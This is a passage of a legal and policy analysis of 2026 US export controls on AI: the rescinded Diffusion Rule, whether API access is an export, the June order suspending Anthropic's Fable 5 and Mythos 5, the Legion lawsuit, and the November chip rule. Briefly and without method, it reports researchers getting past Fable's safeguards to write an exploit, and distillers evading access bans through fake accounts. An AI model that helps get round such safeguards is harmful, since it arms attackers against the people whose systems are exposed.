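In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged how the Commerce Department had dropped the rule. She asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must submit such rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. The GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, in May 2026. A GAO decision cannot amend the EAR, so the framework stayed in place until BIS acted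 again.

BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through a new rule mainly about Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in other countries. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), does not mention the Diffusion Rule. The Vanguard USA reports that the new rule formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the framework and describes them as never enforced. The new rule took effect on publication on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Its official citation is 91 FR 74970 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

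The framework added both ECCN 4E091 and Supplement No. 10 to the EAR, so rescinding its regulations should have removed both, including the API-only clause. A company with weights abroad should still check the amended regulations entry by entry, because BIS had earlier planned to rescind only part of the framework. The November rule is also an interim final rule, which BIS could revise after the comment period. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

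### Laws that still ask for weight security

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that BIS chose. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

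The California law lets the developer choose the security measures. It does not limit the output rate, require a narrow API or restrict the countries where a developer may keep copies. A developer with weak but honestly described security could comply with this part of the law. Developers must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a frontier model without the developer having to report it.

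The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the provider of such a model to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The act does not define "adequately", but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code set a goal of securing their models against insiders and non-state outside attackers. The recommended measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, and hardened interfaces with limits on their output rate.

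The European code shares several ideas with paragraph 15(c), but not the six-month test. It also exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption compares capabilities directly, which avoids the flaw in the American one, although someone still has to decide which model is more capable. The code applies to a provider's security wherever the weights are, whereas the American rule mainly set conditions for copies abroad. But a company can refuse to sign the code and try to show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

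## Whether access through an API is itself an export

Providing a model only through an API avoids export controls if answering a foreign user's question does not count as an export. That question did not arise under the 2025 rule because it put no new limits on API customers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Several lawyers doubt that the department had the power to require the licence.

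### What the law treats as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover shipments abroad and also "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person. The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

Model weights fit export rules fairly well. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". But an API customer receives only text, so a regulator who wants to control API use has to argue that using a model "releases" it, or that the text is controlled technology.

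### What BIS told cloud companies

Before 2026, the closest guidance from BIS was an advisory opinion on cloud computing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). BIS wrote that renting out computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore does not have to ask about a customer's nationality, but any controlled software or manuals it sends can still be exports.

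The 2009 opinion also has an exception for weapons. A provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help somebody develop chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. Being aware of a high probability that it will do so counts as knowing. An AI developer that identified such a customer through monitoring might therefore need a licence to keep serving that customer, even if API access is not generally an export.

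In 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider does not need a deemed export licence for the foreign administrators it employs to run its systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The Export Compliance Training Institute notes that giving those employees other controlled technology can still require one.

A third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the case most like an AI service, in which customers use a program on a remote server without downloading it. BIS concluded that no software leaves the country when a foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context" without explaining what it meant. That leaves some room to argue that a model's answer can be an export even if the model itself is never transferred.

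These opinions do not settle the question for AI. The 2009 opinion says that different facts may lead to different obligations, and the provider in that case could not see what its customers were running. An AI developer supplies the model and can monitor its answers, which may include working code for a cyberattack. But companies have relied on the opinions for years, and BIS has not withdrawn them. All three were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

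### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company that it needs a licence without publishing a rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

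Such letters are common in the chip trade. In April 2025, BIS used one to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip exports to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to the National Law Review. But those letters usually concern particular buyers or countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

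The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon operational and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. It also says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If those tests are right, the order did little to keep these abilities from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to make Fable available again, and Commerce gave no public reasons when it issued the order.

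On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain his legal authority for the order and the technical evaluations behind it, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

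On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

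Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was "now restored", and the National Law Review wrote later that month that Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions. Both statements can be true because the public never had access to Mythos. Anthropic first restored it to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The remaining limits therefore seem to have come from an arrangement with the government rather than a licence requirement.

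### Whether Commerce had the authority

Commerce cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

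The order applied to foreigners from every country, far beyond the countries in section 744.22. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for all foreigners, including Canadian programmers and Japanese banks.

A more basic objection is that an API customer does not receive the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

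Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A compiler turns source code into object code, which people can hardly read. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, but giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that API access likewise should not count as a release just because customers could laboriously copy the model's ability.

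This is a good legal analogy, although the alleged campaigns against Claude suggest that distillation happens in practice. But the distiller ends up with a different model, so the developer still has not released the original.

Rozenshtein suggests another basis for the order. The EAR define technology partly as information needed to develop or use controlled items. If a model writes instructions for a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might count as technology, and the developer has plainly released them to the user. But this argument covers only dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including help with a spreadsheet, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones. The main factual dispute between the company and the government was whether the filters could do so.

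Existing controls on weights would not have helped Commerce, because the 2025 entry did not cover API customers. That entry was still formally in the regulations that June, although the Harvard essay treats it as already gone. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia do cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute. That statute protects the free flow of "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

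The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to foreign employees who could open the weight files. Rozenshtein notes that applying it to them could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June after its programmers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of joining the case.

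Legion argues that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, and that Fable and its answers are protected informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could impose similar curbs on another company, such as OpenAI.

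Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. The government could argue that this made the case moot, and Legion could reply that Commerce might issue a similar letter at any time. A limited search up to December 2026 found coverage only from around the time of filing, so it is unclear whether the case is still open. The search also found no report of a ruling on whether API access is an export.

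### The November rule on rented chips

In November 2026, BIS issued the rule that formally rescinded the 2025 framework. The rule added section 744.24 to the EAR, which deals with remote use of chips. This differs from remote use of a model because someone who rents chips chooses the software and can train a model on them, while an API customer can only use the model the developer offers.

A chip rule that BIS issued in January (Federal Register, 2026) required foreign buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

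The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips and servers, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides too much computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) across all the chips involved, or about 750 H100s.

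For example, a data centre in Frankfurt that rented 500 H100s to a Chinese company's German subsidiary would be below the limit. If it were linked to a data centre in Madrid that rented the same customer another 400, BIS would count 900 chips and the limit would apply. If an operator already has the chips and later starts renting out enough of them for the limit to apply, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

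The limit is low for frontier training. Training Grok 4 on 750 H100s would take

246 million chip-hours ÷ 750 ≈ 328,000 hours,

or about 37 years. But the same chips could run 46 copies of a trillion-parameter model at once, with 16 chips per copy, or support a lot of experiments and fine-tuning. Limiting access to chips could also slow down a distiller that already has the answers it wants.

BIS expects suppliers to obtain details of a foreign data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The rule exempts computing for systems that only recommend products or content. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this is inconsistent with the rule's introduction, which requires operators of such systems to get a licence after 90 days. The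 rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

Section 744.24 could still affect some API services. BIS also counts computing power when a data centre's customer uses it to train models for a company in a restricted country or to provide models to one. If an American developer used rented chips in Singapore to serve its model to a large Chinese company, that might count as providing a model, but it is unclear how BIS would divide the computing power of chips that serve thousands of customers at once. The rule would apparently not apply if the chips had never left the United States, because nobody would have exported them.

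| What the foreign user gets | Position after the November rule |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | The 2025 licence requirement is gone, but BIS could still send a company an is-informed letter |
| Answers through an API | No general licence requirement; Commerce claimed the power to impose one in June 2026 |
| Use of rented chips abroad | The hardware needs a licence above 12 million TPP for companies based in China, Macau or another restricted country |

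WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions BIS's authority for parts of the November rule, because the rule seems to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to their customers. BIS nevertheless has a stronger case for this rule than for the Anthropic order. The chips physically leave the United States, and the EAR already restrict how buyers may use them, whereas Anthropic's API customers did not receive its weights.

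### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items covered by the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November. It will lapse if the current Congress does not finish passing it before the new one begins in January 2027.

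BIS supported the bill, according to WilmerHale. Its support makes it harder for the government to claim it already had the power, although agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they have.

The bill would give BIS a clear basis for controlling rented chips. For models, BIS would no longer have to argue that an answer releases the technology behind it. It would still have to decide which models to control, and the 2025 entry for weights is gone. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category on its control list, with technical criteria, so that every developer knows which models the government is worried about. The bill would not set such criteria, limit the use of secret letters, or resolve the objection that a model's answers are protected speech.

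### Whether the government should control access

The best argument for controlling access is that securing the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model. Even if the weights stay encrypted, a criminal can use the model to help with a cyberattack, and a competitor can collect training examples from it. The government can withdraw API access within hours, but it cannot recall stolen or published weights. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis says the June order may have reflected a legitimate security concern but may also have been disproportionate.

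Shortly before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have a related power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Commerce instead used a secret letter with no published standard.

Nationality is also a poor test of who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while an Italian hospital's security team lost access. Distillers already use thousands of false accounts and stolen login details, so a ban on foreigners would need strict identity checks to stop them. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Honest customers would have to provide this data, but a distiller could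 still get around the ban by hiring an American to open an account.

The think tank CEPA says the sudden shutdown also hurt people defending computer systems and angered Europeans. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that being able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. A foreign business cannot plan for a letter it will never see. It can keep a second supplier ready, but another American supplier might receive a similar letter.

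Informal pressure may have the same effect. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release and expressly created no licensing requirement. But a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse a government request.

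Some customers may respond by moving to open-weight models, which no government can switch off once a customer has a copy. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that excessive controls encourage buyers to switch and other countries to develop alternatives. In mid-2026, Chinese models already handled about 61 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to the National Law Review. That figure covers only one platform, and low prices could explain much of it. There is no good evidence yet of how many customers left because of the June order.

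If users leave, the government loses some of the control it wanted. An order intended to prevent cyberattacks could move some users to models that no provider monitors, which would make attacks harder to detect.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate security risks and for proportionate remedies. Anthropic has proposed rating safeguard bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily others could find them. In the Fable case, the eventual fix was a better classifier. A temporary block on cybersecurity requests might have given Anthropic time to build it while other users kept working, if the company could have enforced the block reliably.
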